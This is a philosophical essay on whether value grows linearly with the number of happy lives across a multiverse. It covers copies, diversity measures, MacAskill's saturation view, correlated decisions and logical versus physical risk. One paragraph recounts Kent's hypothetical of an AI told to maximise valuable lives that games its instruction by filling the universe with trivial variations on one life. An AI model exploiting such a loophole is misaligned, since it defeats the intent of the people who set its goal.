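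Bruno (2008), writing on a mailing list, called Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". Wanting our actions to matter doesn't show how many experiences there are. In Bruno's view, ethics still applies even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Bostrom could answer that the question of how many experiences there are gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence, so we can legitimately use those consequences to settle it. Bruno's alternative also still depends on numbers, because if it matters how common a history is, making a happy one more common is an improvement, even if that history already exists somewhere.

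Duplication doesn't guarantee a whole number of experiences. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise while it runs a conscious program. Drawing an imaginary line along the wires doesn't create a second experience, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated. The second experience must therefore appear when the insulation is added, because each half could then respond to different inputs. But a leaky insulator separates the halves only partly, and Bostrom argues that some cases like this involve a fractional quantity of experience, such as 1.78 or 0.85. The likeness claim can accommodate this, because a utility function can take 1.78 lives as its input as easily as two.

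### Copies in a very large universe

If someone gives no value to extra identical copies, the vast background that Hubinger relies on makes any life they add more likely to have no value, because it is more likely to exist already.

Suppose there are D possible happy lives and each life in the universe is equally likely to be any of them. If N lives exist, the expected number of distinct ones is about D(1 − exp(−N/D)). This is the exponential saturation that caused trouble for Hubinger earlier, with D in place of k, so a larger background doesn't make the curve straighter. But D is presumably enormous for human lives, and whenever D is much larger than the number of lives at stake, twice as many new lives still add twice as many distinct ones on average. A larger background does lower the value of each new life. If N is ten times D, only about one new life in 22,000 is the first of its kind,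 and in an infinite universe none is.

Timothy Chan's essay *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* tries to avoid this result. On his view, a moment of experience has the same value however many exact copies of it exist, because the same "someone" feels it only once. But we can change the distribution of experiences that follow it. If 80 out of 100 copies go on to have a happy future, helping another ten raises the chance of a happy future from 80% to 90%. The number of copies helped therefore still matters, but as a proportion of the total.

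How this applies to Dai's simulations depends on whether a copy that stops counts as having a future. If it does, and that future is worth nothing, both options give the inhabitants a 1% chance of continuing. If the distribution excludes copies that stop, option A guarantees that the inhabitants continue.

In a shorter post, Chan argues that people might gladly accept fewer exact copies of themselves in return for higher welfare, which total utilitarianism can forbid. Total utilitarianism can also recommend concentrating suffering in one copy. It ranks 100 copies at welfare −2, a total of −200, below one copy at −100, although anyone who can't feel how many copies she has would rather be at −2. But this argument assumes that being unable to notice a copy is a reason not to count it, and nobody notices the absence of a stranger on another continent either. If each copy has its own experience,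 each bears part of the loss.

### Ignoring copies under many worlds

Hubinger gets his vast background from the Everett interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring copies. Suppose a quantum measurement gives 0 two thirds of the time and 1 the rest of the time. According to Everett, both results occur, in branches with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Everett's followers have to explain why an observer who knows that both results will happen should treat these weights as probabilities.

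Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll consider the moment after the measurement, before the observer has learned the result. Each branch now contains a copy of her in the same conscious state, and each copy can wonder which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll argue that the branch weights give the only reasonable answer. But if the copies share a single experience, there is no fact about which of them is having it, so her question has no answer.

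David Deutsch's explanation is based on how a rational person would value games whose prizes depend on a measurement. His reasoning can be carried over to twelve computers that are all having the same conscious experience. Suppose six of them will get a reward x and six will get y, and write V(x, y) for the value of this game. Deutsch assumes that adding an amount to both rewards adds the same amount to V, that reversing the signs of both rewards reverses the sign of V, and that it doesn't matter which group gets which reward. Subtracting x + y from both rewards turns them into −y and −x, so

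V(x, y) − (x + y) = V(−y, −x) = −V(x, y)

and V(x, y) must be (x + y)/2. Similar reasoning shows that a game with three equal groups is worth the average of the three rewards.

Now suppose eight computers get x and four get y. In a second game, four of the eight gain z and the other four lose z. This game is worth nothing to its players, so adding it shouldn't change the total value. There are now three groups of four, with rewards x + z, x − z and y, and their average is (2x + y)/3. The group of eight therefore counts twice as much as the group of four. A person who ignores copies can't accept this, because she counts only one experience of x and one of y. She has to reject a step in the argument, so she can't use the argument to explain the weights of branches.

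She could count distinct experiences instead, but a simple count gives the wrong frequencies. After 900 measurements, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible records of results, and most of them contain about 450 0s, whereas experimenters would find about 600. Events elsewhere also split the branches and may change the count, though it is hard to see why they would make it correct. Ignoring copies therefore rules out two of the most appealing explanations of why the Everett interpretation's predictions come true, although this doesn't prove that it contradicts the interpretation.

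Ignoring copies raises a further problem if conscious lives can run on computers. Someone could generate a program from a quantum source of randomness and run it. Every program that fits on the machine would then run in some branch, so all digital lives up to that size would already exist, and adding another would be worthless to someone who ignores copies. Those who rely on Everett branches for their background therefore have good reason to count copies by the weight of their branches, which gives linear returns again.

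Dai admits that his intuition doesn't fully extend to quantum branches. If it did, we shouldn't care much about dying as long as copies of us lived on in other branches. He has no theory of why the intuition stops there, and his later case of the two Earths raises the same question. Both cases depend on whether a probability for one agent is interchangeable with a number of nearly identical agents, a puzzle that *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* raises. If they are interchangeable, anyone who weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability should also weigh copies in proportion to their number, and Dai should be indifferent between A and B.

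### Can people be irreplaceable and still count equally?

Another comment on Dai's post describes a disturbing consequence of counting copies. Suppose 90 of 100 copies get a good outcome and the other ten get the same outcome plus a speck of dust in the eye. Shutting down the ten and replacing them with duplicates of the luckier copies would raise the total value, even if the ten were content and wanted to go on living. This makes people seem replaceable, a problem that would also arise for ten people who resembled nobody else.

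Philosophers have long made this complaint about utilitarianism. John Rawls wrote that it doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. Peter Singer wrote that utilitarians seem to view sentient beings as containers of something valuable, where breaking one doesn't matter if we can pour its contents into another.

Chappell answers part of the complaint by refining what utilitarians count. Besides preventing future happiness, death cuts short a person's plans and projects, which is bad in itself. Killing someone in the prime of life and creating a slightly happier substitute can therefore make the world worse. The same applies to the ten copies, since an interrupted life and its replacement aren't equivalent to one complete life. A person can accept this and still think that value scales linearly with the number of complete happy lives.

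The rest of the complaint concerns the utilitarian's attitude to people. Chappell distinguishes two versions of the theory. On token-monistic utilitarianism, only total welfare has value for its own sake, and each person's happiness is a means of increasing it. He agrees that this is morally perverse. On token-pluralistic utilitarianism, your happiness and mine are separate final values of equal weight. Someone who holds this version wants each of us to do well for our own sake. If she must harm one person to help another more, she does it with regret, whereas she would have no reason to regret spending $5 to earn $10.

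Both versions rank outcomes the same way. If we can save either five people or one, both rank saving the five higher, but only the pluralist sees the one person's death as a loss that saving the five doesn't cancel. So a person can regret that death and think that nobody is replaceable, yet still choose by the number of lives saved, counting each further life as much as the last.

Imprecise values would be more of a threat, because if two lives were only roughly equal in value, adding a dollar to one side might not settle which to save, and a single number could no longer represent her preferences. Chappell thinks utilitarians can accept such imprecision if they find it plausible, but that respect for persons doesn't require it, since we can be torn between two people and still choose based on the smallest extra benefit.

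He also contrasts choosing between a great painting and an equally great sculpture with choosing between two ways of saving the same painting. Being torn makes sense only in the first case, because in the second the same painting survives either way. The dispute about copies is similar, since those who count every copy think there are two people to save, while those who ignore extra copies think there are two ways of saving one person.

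Chappell's account is hardest to apply to people who don't yet exist, and they make up most of the lives at stake when humanity chooses between a small future and a vast one. We can't want a happy life for the sake of a particular person if that person never exists. He suggests that we can still want each possible life separately, for the sake of the world, so that it matters whether Bill or Max has a happy child. But he concedes that we may be right to be indifferent about who the hundredth child born in the year 2500 is. If so, he argues, every moral theory has to treat distant future people as fungible, so this is no more a problem for utilitarians than for anyone else.

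## If diversity matters, do returns diminish or increase?

Hubinger cares about the diversity of human experience across the multiverse, but he thinks his conclusion still holds, because it is probably easier to keep happy lives different from one another if they are concentrated than if they are spread over many universes. When Wei Dai asked what this had to do with linear returns, Hubinger replied that caring about diversity pushes returns within one universe towards increasing.

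Dai suggested that someone might instead care only about the diversity of experience in this Everett branch. As humanity settles more stars and galaxies, each new life becomes more likely to repeat an earlier one, or to resemble it so closely that this person values it less, so their returns to happy lives would diminish. Hubinger thought this was silly to care about, since he saw no reason to treat separate branches differently from distant places. He added that if lives in other branches are very similar and lives in distant galaxies are very diverse, that favours concentrating happy lives in one branch, which implies increasing returns.

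The exchange took place in June and July 2023 and contained no calculations. Who is right depends on how likely each additional life is to be new, and simple models can produce diminishing, linear or increasing returns.

### A million equally likely kinds

Suppose there are K kinds of happy life, each new life is equally likely to be of any kind, and a person values only the number of kinds that exist. As with distinct lives in the previous section, m random lives produce about K(1 − exp(−m/K)) kinds on average. If K is a million, 100,000 lives produce about 95,000 kinds, a million lives produce about 632,000, and three million produce about 950,000. The last two million lives add only about half as many kinds as the first million.

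She can be risk-neutral about kinds and still be cautious about lives. A million lives for certain would give her 632,000 kinds, while a coin flip between three million lives and none would give her 475,000 on average, so she would choose the certain million.

If N background lives already exist, n further lives add this many kinds on average:

K · exp(−N/K) · (1 − exp(−n/K))

This is exponential saturation again, so she takes the sure million whatever N is. Dai's diminishing returns would therefore have the same shape if she counted the kinds in every branch rather than only one.

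The restriction matters for a different reason. Returns diminish noticeably only if n is a sizeable fraction of K. If n is that large and the background N is far larger than n, as Hubinger assumes, then N is also far larger than K, and hardly any new life is of a new kind. Suppose the background is a thousand times the local change. When a linear estimate is 1% too high, n is 2% of K and N is 20 times K, so only about one new life in 485 million is the first of its kind. Someone who also gives happy lives a little value regardless of kind will then choose almost entirely by the number of happy lives. If she counts only the kinds in her own branch, and few people have lived there, returns can diminish noticeably while most kinds are still missing.

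### Common kinds and rare kinds

Genes, climates and customs make some kinds of life much more common than others. Suppose a million common kinds account for 99.9% of lives, a trillion rare kinds account for the rest, and all kinds within each group are equally likely. The table shows how many new kinds one million or three million further lives add on average, both in this case and in the earlier case of a million equally likely kinds.

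| Background lives | Equal kinds, 1 million lives | Equal kinds, 3 million lives | Common and rare kinds, 1 million lives | Common and rare kinds, 3 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 632,000 | 950,000 | 633,000 | 953,000 |
| 5 million | 4,260 | 6,400 | 5,280 | 9,430 |
| 10 million | 29 | 43 | 1,030 | 3,040 |

If all kinds are equally common, three million lives add about 1.5 times as many new kinds as one million, whatever the size of the background. If some kinds are common and others rare, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8 and then to almost 3 as the background grows, because a large background already contains the common kinds, and a few million more lives barely reduce the number of rare kinds still missing. She prefers the coin flip when the ratio is above 2, so she takes the sure million against a background of 5 million but gambles against a background of 10 million.

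In this model, the curvature at N is the average frequency of the kinds still missing, weighted by how likely the next life is to be of each. It falls as the background grows. If the number of kinds is finite, the curvature can't fall below the frequency of the rarest kind, so returns eventually saturate exponentially. If there is always a rarer kind, the curvature falls towards zero and Hubinger's argument works. For example, if the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third is a ninth as frequent, and so on, the expected number of kinds is about 1.38 times the square root of the number of lives. A person who values kinds linearly has square-root returns to lives, and these are nearly linear when the background is large.

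### Choosing lives to be new

Random draws leave out Hubinger's reason for concentrating lives, which is that people can avoid repetition. If someone could design every new life to differ from all existing ones, returns would be linear until the kinds ran out. With a million possible kinds, of which 400,000 already exist, the next 600,000 lives would add one kind each and any after that would add none.

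Nobody can check which kinds of lives exist in other branches, but a planner could make the lives in her own universe differ from one another. If the background lives are random, each of hers then has the same chance, exp(−N/K), of being of a kind new to the multiverse. So n lives add n · exp(−N/K) kinds on average, and her returns are still linear, with a lower slope.

Concentration does help, as Hubinger expected. Suppose two universes each have a planner who avoids repetition at home but can't see what the other is doing. If each creates 500,000 lives, choosing at random among a million kinds, about half of each planner's kinds also appear in the other universe, and together they produce about 750,000 kinds. A single planner with a million lives would produce all million. But neither planner gets increasing returns. Given the other's 500,000 lives, each life a planner creates has an even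 chance of being a new kind, from her first to her last. The advantage of concentration comes from having fewer lives in the other universe, which she can't bring about.

### Universes that start alike

For returns to increase, later lives must be more likely to be new than earlier ones. This could happen if universes start out alike and then diverge. Everett branches that have just separated share their whole past, so the next people born in one may closely resemble those born in the others, but their distant descendants may be very different.

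Suppose each of the next ten lives has a 1% chance of being of a new kind, and each of the ten after that has a 50% chance. Ten lives add 0.1 new kinds on average, and twenty add 5.1. Someone who cares only about new kinds would therefore prefer any chance above about 2% of getting twenty lives to the certainty of getting ten. These are the increasing returns that Hubinger expected.

If she also values happy lives as such, the effect is much weaker. Suppose every life counts for 1 and every new kind adds a bonus of 1. Ten lives are worth 10.1 and twenty are worth 25.1, so she needs a 40% chance of twenty, rather than the 50% she would need if she ignored diversity. *Population Ethics and the Value of Variety* treats variety as a "second order" correction to theories such as total and average utilitarianism, and a small correction would change her choices even less.

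The increase also comes from the passage of time, not from the number of people added. If she adds the second ten people now, while the branches are still alike, each of them also has a 1% chance of being new, so twenty lives add exactly twice as much as ten. The model therefore supports gambling on a longer future but not on a larger present population. Returns also stop increasing once almost every life is new, because the chance that a life is new can't rise above 100%.

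Universes could also become more alike. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay on a theory that MacAskill developed with Tarsney, describes how this might happen. If digital minds are possible, a civilisation could look for the life that yields the most welfare from given resources and copy it endlessly. If civilisations everywhere found the same life, later lives would be less likely to be new than earlier ones. If the two chances in the example were swapped, ten lives would add 5 new kinds and twenty would add 5.1.

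Even beings who value variety might converge in this way if each pursued the best life available. In his replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill suggests that variety may therefore be a public good, which they could secure only by agreeing to live different lives. The planner who avoids repetition assumes such an agreement.

### How different is different enough?

All these models need a rule for deciding when two lives are of the same kind. The differences that the rule counts determine how many kinds there are, and therefore the point at which returns stop being linear. Thirty-three yes-or-no features distinguish 8.6 billion kinds of life, roughly one for every person alive. With 173 features, there are more kinds than the 10⁵² future lives in Bostrom's estimate.

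Kent argues that a tiny difference between two lives can't give the second the full value of a new life. If running Alice's life a second time adds no value, it would be strange for the second run to have full value just because one pixel of her visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. He imagines an artificial intelligence told to create as many valuable lives as possible. If we tell it only that identical lives have no independent value, it will probably fill the universe with trivial variations on one life. MacAskill tried to base his theory on Unification, the view that identical brains share one experience, but Unification also implies that we should create a vast number of almost identical lives.

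Kent therefore looks for a measure of the distance between lives and a rule that relates a population's value to those distances. If the space of possible lives is compact, meaning that finitely many regions of any given size can cover it, then a large enough population must contain two lives that are as close together as we like. But Kent notes that the population size at which such repetition becomes unavoidable might be greater than the number of humans who could ever live in the part of the universe we can reach.

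Economists have developed measures of this sort, largely for species conservation. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) calculates a collection's diversity from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new member adds its distance from the nearest existing one. Suppose a whale and a rhinoceros are 1 apart, a shark is 4 from both, and a single species has a diversity of 4. All three together have a diversity of 9, whatever order we add them in. But order does matter for three points in a row, each 1 from the next. If we start at one end, adding the middle point and then the far end contributes 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the far end first contributes 2 + 1 = 3.

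*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) instead defines the diversity of a collection as the total weight of the features that at least one member has, counting each feature once. If being a mammal has a weight of 3, the whale's other features total 1, the rhinoceros's other features total 1, and the shark's features total 4, the results are the same as before. The rhinoceros adds 4 to a collection containing only the shark, but only 1 if the whale is there too.

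They also show that distances between pairs aren't always enough to measure diversity. Suppose four lives are described by four yes-or-no features, and any two lives differ in exactly two features. In one such group, both answers occur for every feature. In another, all four lives share an answer for one feature. The first group is more diverse, even though the distances are identical. A rule of the kind Kent wants may therefore need more information than the distances between lives.

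On any measure of diversity based on features, an item never adds more to a collection than it would add to a smaller part of that collection. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, consider this so natural that they criticise a more general formula of Weitzman's for violating it. So if all lives are random draws from the same pool, later ones can't add more on average than earlier ones. A planner who always picks the life that adds most gets her largest gains first, so her returns can't increase either. Increasing returns require later lives to come from a different pool, as they do when universes diverge.

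The measure can also serve as a utility function. Nehring and Puppe show that a person's utility has this form if she maximises expected utility and never prefers a gamble that gives every feature a lower chance of existing. She is then risk-neutral about features. If she is risk-averse about the number of lives, this is because additional lives can repeat features that already exist.

Her returns still depend on whether she values single features or combinations of them. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have 66 possible answers. If each answer is equally likely, ten random lives will very probably include all 66, so she soon has nothing left to gain if she values only single features. But the answers can be combined in 8.6 billion ways, and ten lives cover at most ten of them, so she still has far more to gain if she values every combination.

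### When every kind already exists

If there are a million equally likely kinds of life, then after about 14 million random lives, fewer than one kind is missing on average. The number of lives needed grows only a little faster than the number of kinds. Even with 10³⁰ kinds, it is only about 69 times the number of kinds. So if the multiverse contains far more lives than there are kinds, or infinitely many lives, every kind that can arise at random almost certainly exists already. A person who values only the existence of each kind would then have no reason to add another happy life. She would also be indifferent to human extinction, because every kind of life we have here would still exist elsewhere.

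She could avoid this, at least in a finite multiverse, by caring how many lives of each kind exist. MacAskill's theory works this way. He imagines all possible kinds of experience as a landscape in which similar kinds are close together. Each good experience adds to the total at its own location and nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A function that rises towards a ceiling converts the total at each location into value, and the value of the world is the sum of these values, minus a similar sum for suffering. In a toy version with nine kinds, no number of copies of one life can bring the value above 6, while a varied population can approach 9. A second copy of a wonderful life is worth almost as much as the first, and further copies are worth much less only when there are already a great many similar lives.

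Whether this preserves linear returns depends on the function. With the saturating fraction x/(1 + x), where x is the total at a location, a large background of similar lives makes returns to further lives nearly linear, as before, but each adds less value than it would at an empty location. At x = 10, a small addition is worth 1/121 as much.

MacAskill wants his theory to agree with total utilitarianism in ordinary cases. One function he suggests for this is x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which is almost exactly linear until it nears its ceiling. Its curvature starts at zero, peaks when x is about 1.25 and then falls back towards zero, so a large enough background of similar lives makes returns nearly linear here too. But at x = 10, a small addition is worth only about a hundred-billionth of its worth at an empty location. The more closely the theory agrees with total utilitarianism for small populations,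 the less a further life is worth in a saturated multiverse.

In an infinite universe, the total at some locations may be infinite, and a further life there adds nothing. According to Forethought's essay, this may be true of every location, and that "may well be the world we live in". One response is to accept that the world can't get any better. The other, which MacAskill leans towards, is to measure the totals with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each further life then adds an infinitesimal amount of value. With the function x/(1 + x), twice as many lives add almost exactly twice as much, so returns are linear again. But any ordinary difference in value outweighs these infinitesimal gains, so they can only break ties.

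Another approach is to measure how common each kind is relative to the others. Nehring and Puppe distinguish absolute diversity, which never falls when we add something, from relative diversity, which falls if we keep adding copies of what is already common. The Simpson index, a standard measure in ecology, is the probability that two random members of a population are the same kind. One divided by this probability gives the effective number of kinds.

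Suppose only two kinds of happy life are possible, and the multiverse contains 10¹⁵ happy lives, 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Two lives picked at random are of the same kind 82% of the time, so the effective number of kinds is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Adding 10 billion lives of the rarer kind raises this number by about 0.00002, and adding 20 billion raises it by about twice as much, so returns are nearly linear even though both kinds already exist. But adding 10 billion lives of the more common kind lowers it by about 0.000002, so someone who cared only about this measure would oppose creating them, however happy they were. An average utilitarian who can add only lives that are below average is in much the same position.

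There is also no obvious way to choose between such measures. Suppose one population has three kinds, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another has two kinds with equal shares. Counting kinds gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, and the Simpson measure gives 2.17 and 2, so both rank the first as more diverse. A measure based only on the largest share gives 1.67 and 2, so it ranks the second as more diverse. Nehring and Puppe point out that nobody has explained how to decide how much weight evenness should get. All these measures also treat any two kinds as completely different.

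Relative frequencies alone don't solve the infinite case, because adding a finite number of lives can't change the proportions in an infinite population. Weighting lives by their Everett branches would help, since each branch has a definite share of the total weight and a choice made in one branch can shift the proportions slightly.

### Is variety valuable for its own sake?

*Duplicating Universe (2015)* imagines a god who watches our universe from beginning to end, decides that it was good overall, and replays it. On what the post calls the summative view, the replay doubles the world's goodness. The post's author is torn between this view and three others. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical emulations of Alice are less good than emulations of a billion different people. Diminishing returns are usually explained by our getting tired of things, as we do of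 oranges after the tenth. That explanation doesn't apply to Alice, because nobody outside the computers meets her and she doesn't remember her other runs.

MacAskill compares a world of very different and excellent lives, which he calls Variety, with Homogeneity, a world of the same size in which everyone has an exact copy of the best of those lives. He thinks Variety is better, but this conflicts with two common principles. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare of the best-off person is an improvement by the Pareto principle, because some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The resulting world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good by the principle of anonymity, on which only those numbers matter. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety, and anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the principles.

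He argues for doing so mainly by analogy. Most people offered an extremely long life would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one, even if they could never get bored. If variety is good within a life, it may also be good across lives. And Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its thousandth replica.

Sceptics can explain these reactions without assuming that variety is valuable in itself. Variety helps people explore and learn, and if we aren't sure which lives are best, it makes sense to have several kinds. MacAskill still prefers Variety after allowing for this, though he accepts that many people don't share the intuition. One critic said that if he had no memory of earlier experiences, he would choose the best one every time. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same analogy, so it is weak evidence.

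The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept similar trade-offs. But this theory, unlike those views about art and nature, is supposed to be about the value of people's lives. The critic who would always choose the best experience also said that if he learned a clone had had the same wonderful experience a week before him, he wouldn't think his own had been any less good. A defender of the theory can agree that the experience was just as good for him and still say that it added less to the world.

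If the theory applied to whole lives, it could also recommend helping people with unusual lives ahead of worse-off people with common ones, even when the benefit to them was smaller. MacAskill therefore prefers to apply it to experiences. Kent raises the related worry that any measure of similarity could count some groups of living people as worth less than others because they are too alike.

Suffering is a harder problem. *The Reified Referent* warns that valuing variety may widen the range of experiences, which is dangerous for anyone who cares more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness. And if suffering saturates as happiness does, MacAskill's theory shares a problem with the bounded views discussed earlier: in a bad enough world, it could be better to add a trillion terrible lives and one mildly good life of a new kind than to add nobody. MacAskill considers the treatment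 of very bad worlds the strongest objection to his theory. He replies that such cases are highly unusual because they involve astronomical numbers of near-copies, but they might be normal in a multiverse as large as Hubinger's.

The alternative is to let the value of happiness saturate and count suffering linearly. In a multiverse where every kind of happiness is already common, further happy lives would add almost no value, while each further life of suffering would count in full. A person with these values would reject a future of ten billion wonderful lives if it also contained a single terrible one.

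## Which risks does the argument cover?

In his calculation, Hubinger treats the rest of the multiverse as fixed while one person chooses. Max H, a commenter on his post, doubted that this is possible. Someone who acts to increase the number of happy people here may in effect be deciding for everyone in the multiverse who is similar enough to make the same choice for the same reasons. That decision would then change the total by far more than one world's worth of lives. Hubinger agreed that his argument was most likely to fail on this point. He still thought that the multiverse was too large, and the correlation between very different versions of the Earth too weak, for such linked choices to change the conclusion much.

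### Deciding for similar agents

Whether a person who chooses for one world should count what similar agents do depends on her decision theory. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. The million is there only if the predictor expected you to take the opaque box alone. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what they contain. Under evidential decision theory, you judge each option by what you should expect if you choose it, so you should take only the opaque box. Under updateless decision theory, you pick the output of your decision procedure that would be best, given that every copy of you runs the same procedure. The person choosing for one world therefore has to consider what her counterparts will do if she makes a particular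 choice under the last two theories, but she can treat their choices as fixed under the causal theory.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should follow evidential decision theory when it conflicts with causal decision theory, even if she finds the causal theory much more probable. She should hedge between the two, they say, by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. If they are right, Max H's objection matters to causal decision theorists too.

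### The same choice in a million worlds

Suppose there are M worlds, each with 1 billion happy lives and one person whose utility is logarithmic in the total number of happy lives across all worlds. Each person chooses between adding 4 billion lives for certain and an even chance of adding 10 billion or none, and they all choose alike. If they take the sure option, the total rises from M billion to 5M billion. If they gamble and each world has its own coin flip, about half win, so the total is close to 6M billion. If one coin flip decides for all of them, the total is either 11M billion or still M billion.

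The table shows the expected gain in utility.

| Number of worlds | Sure option | Gamble, separate coins | Gamble, one shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.609 | 1.199 | 1.199 |
| 2 | 1.609 | 1.495 | 1.199 |
| 3 | 1.609 | 1.613 | 1.199 |
| 10 | 1.609 | 1.753 | 1.199 |
| 1 million | 1.609 | 1.792 | 1.199 |

If each world flips its own coin, three worlds are enough to make the gamble better. With a million worlds, the share of heads will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2%, so the total is nearly certain. If all the worlds share one coin flip, the sure option is better no matter how many worlds there are. Correlated choices therefore make people bolder only if the outcomes are not correlated too.

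Wilkinson (2022) generalises this in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, arguing that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory must in practice be risk-neutral when making moral decisions. In one of his examples, an agent can rescue one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. With square-root utility and no background value, she prefers to rescue the one. But if a thousand agents face the same choice and their gambles are independent, she slightly prefers that they all gamble. Wilkinson notes that someone who finds risk neutrality absurd could treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

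The argument also covers some people whom Hubinger's doesn't. Someone with linear returns and Buchak's kind of caution, who squares every probability of doing better, refuses the gamble if she chooses for only one world. But if she chooses for eight worlds, each with its own coin, she values the gamble at slightly more than 4 billion lives per world, so she takes it.

Exponential saturation is again an exception. With k = 5 billion, the sure option leaves 45% of the gap between utility and its ceiling, while the gamble leaves 57% on average. Each further world with its own coin multiplies the remaining gap by that option's percentage again, so the sure option's relative lead grows. Wilkinson also points out that, for any finite number of agents, some people are cautious enough to refuse the gamble.

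Wilkinson finds that agents who are only weakly correlated with her don't change the result if there are enough of them. Agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does would reverse it if they were in the majority. He thinks we should expect them to be a minority, because the agents we know tend to resemble us, and we would be in a surprisingly special position if most others didn't. He is inferring this from a very small sample, but there seems to be no evidence for the opposite.

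### Doomsday devices and the digits of pi

A mathematical fact can serve as a coin that lands the same way in every world. The trillionth digit of pi, for example, is the same in every Everett branch, but someone who doesn't know it can still reasonably assign a probability of one half to its being even. Betting on the digit is a logical risk, whereas betting on a quantum measurement is a physical risk, because its result differs between branches.

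The mathematician Scott Garrabrant imagined a doomsday device that flips a coin and destroys the Earth if it lands heads. He would prefer a quantum coin to a logical one, because destroying the world in all universes seems to him much more than twice as bad as destroying it in half of them. In his 2019 post *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Wei Dai described a similar choice, offered by a powerful being called Omega in every branch that contains some version of you. Omega destroys the universe under option A if the trillionth digits of pi and e are equal, and under option B if a quantum random number generator picks 0 from the ten digits. Each option seems to carry a 10% risk, but Dai prefers B because it can't destroy every branch. He asked how much more risk we should accept under B before becoming indifferent between the two.

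A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that diminishing returns are enough to explain this preference. Suppose that T happy lives exist across all branches if nothing goes wrong. A physical risk of one half leaves T/2 lives for certain, with a utility of u(T/2). A logical risk of one half has an expected utility of ½u(T) + ½u(0), which is lower if returns diminish. For example, with u = √x and T = 1, the physical risk gives a utility of 0.71 and the logical risk an expected utility of 0.5.

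This also suggests an answer to Dai's question. With square-root returns and no happy lives beyond Omega's reach, a logical risk of 10% is as bad as a physical risk of 19%. But if ten times as many happy lives exist in places where Omega never appears, it is only as bad as a physical risk of 10.2%. Diminishing returns therefore produce a strong preference for physical risk only if worlds containing versions of us hold a large share of all happy lives. The commenter also strongly wanted at least some humans to exist. That would justify a stronger preference, but it gives human survival a value that happy lives elsewhere can't replace, so it differs from a desire for happy lives in general.

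Another commenter suggested that the preference comes from imagining "doors" between worlds. If a door connects two rooms of animals, killing all the animals in one room is better than taking an even chance of killing those in both, because the survivors can repopulate the empty room. Nobody knows of a door between Everett branches, so the analogy may explain why people have the preference without justifying it.

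### Where the chances enter the calculation

If a person counts happy lives across all branches, she should treat the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose she is considering several hypotheses about the logical facts, and hypothesis i has probability pᵢ. If her option would produce a total of Tᵢ lives under that hypothesis, with each branch's lives weighted by the weight of the branch, the option's value is

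p₁u(T₁) + p₂u(T₂) + …

Physical chances affect the totals inside u, while logical chances are the weights outside it. Garrabrant draws a similar distinction in describing updateless decision theory, where a 99% physical chance of a reward means that 99% of an agent's copies receive it. How much the agent wants this depends on her preferences, but her uncertainty about logical facts is still a matter of belief.

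If the Everett interpretation is true and a quantum coin decides the gamble on 10 billion lives, each choice has only one possible total, and gambling gives the higher one. Anyone who prefers more happy lives should therefore gamble, even if her utility has a kink or saturates exponentially, and even if there is no background and there are no similar agents. The earlier calculations, in which the gamble had two possible totals, apply to logical risks or to a world with a single history.

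Lukas Finnveden made this distinction in reply to Hubinger. He wrote that if separation between branches is like separation in space, this implies only that we should be linear about gambles whose outcomes differ between branches. To justify linearity about logical risks, we still need Hubinger's premise that the lives at stake are a tiny part of the total.

### How much of the result is shared?

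Dai's examples of physical risks are global nuclear war, natural pandemics and asteroid strikes. His examples of logical risks include the possibilities that dangerous synthetic biology is easy and that making AI safe requires very difficult global coordination. Many risks are partly physical and partly logical. Whether an asteroid hits the Earth next year may already be settled in every branch that split from ours recently, but not in branches that split long ago. Whether a pandemic kills everyone could depend both on chance mutations and on facts about biology that hold everywhere.

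Only the shared part of a risk calls for caution. Suppose the million worlds gamble separately, but an unknown fact determines whether the chance of success is high everywhere or low everywhere. If that chance is equally likely to be 70% or 30%, the average rises to either 8 or 4 billion lives per world. A person with logarithmic utility gambles, because her expected gain in utility is 1.73, compared with 1.61 for the sure option. She switches to the sure option only if the two possible chances are further apart than about 83% and 17%.

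Wilkinson considers the same problem. If one agent's risky strategy succeeds, this may be evidence that it succeeds elsewhere, so the results aren't independent. He replies that averages still settle down if the correlation between results fades to zero with distance. He finds this plausible because our results are weaker evidence about the results of agents further away. That is reasonable for local accidents, but not for a digit of pi, which is the same at any distance. A strategy whose success depends on a general fact about biology could also succeed almost everywhere or fail almost everywhere.

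Even when the coin is fully shared, she has reason to be cautious only if enough worlds depend on it. Suppose every world has 1 billion happy lives, but only some have agents who face this choice and decide as she does. With logarithmic utility, she takes the sure 4 billion if more than one world in eight shares the choice and the coin, and gambles if fewer do. This supports Hubinger's reply to Max H, since very different versions of the Earth may well share neither the choice nor the coin. But whether the correlation is weak enough depends on how much is at stake. If the stakes are a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to one world in 8,000.

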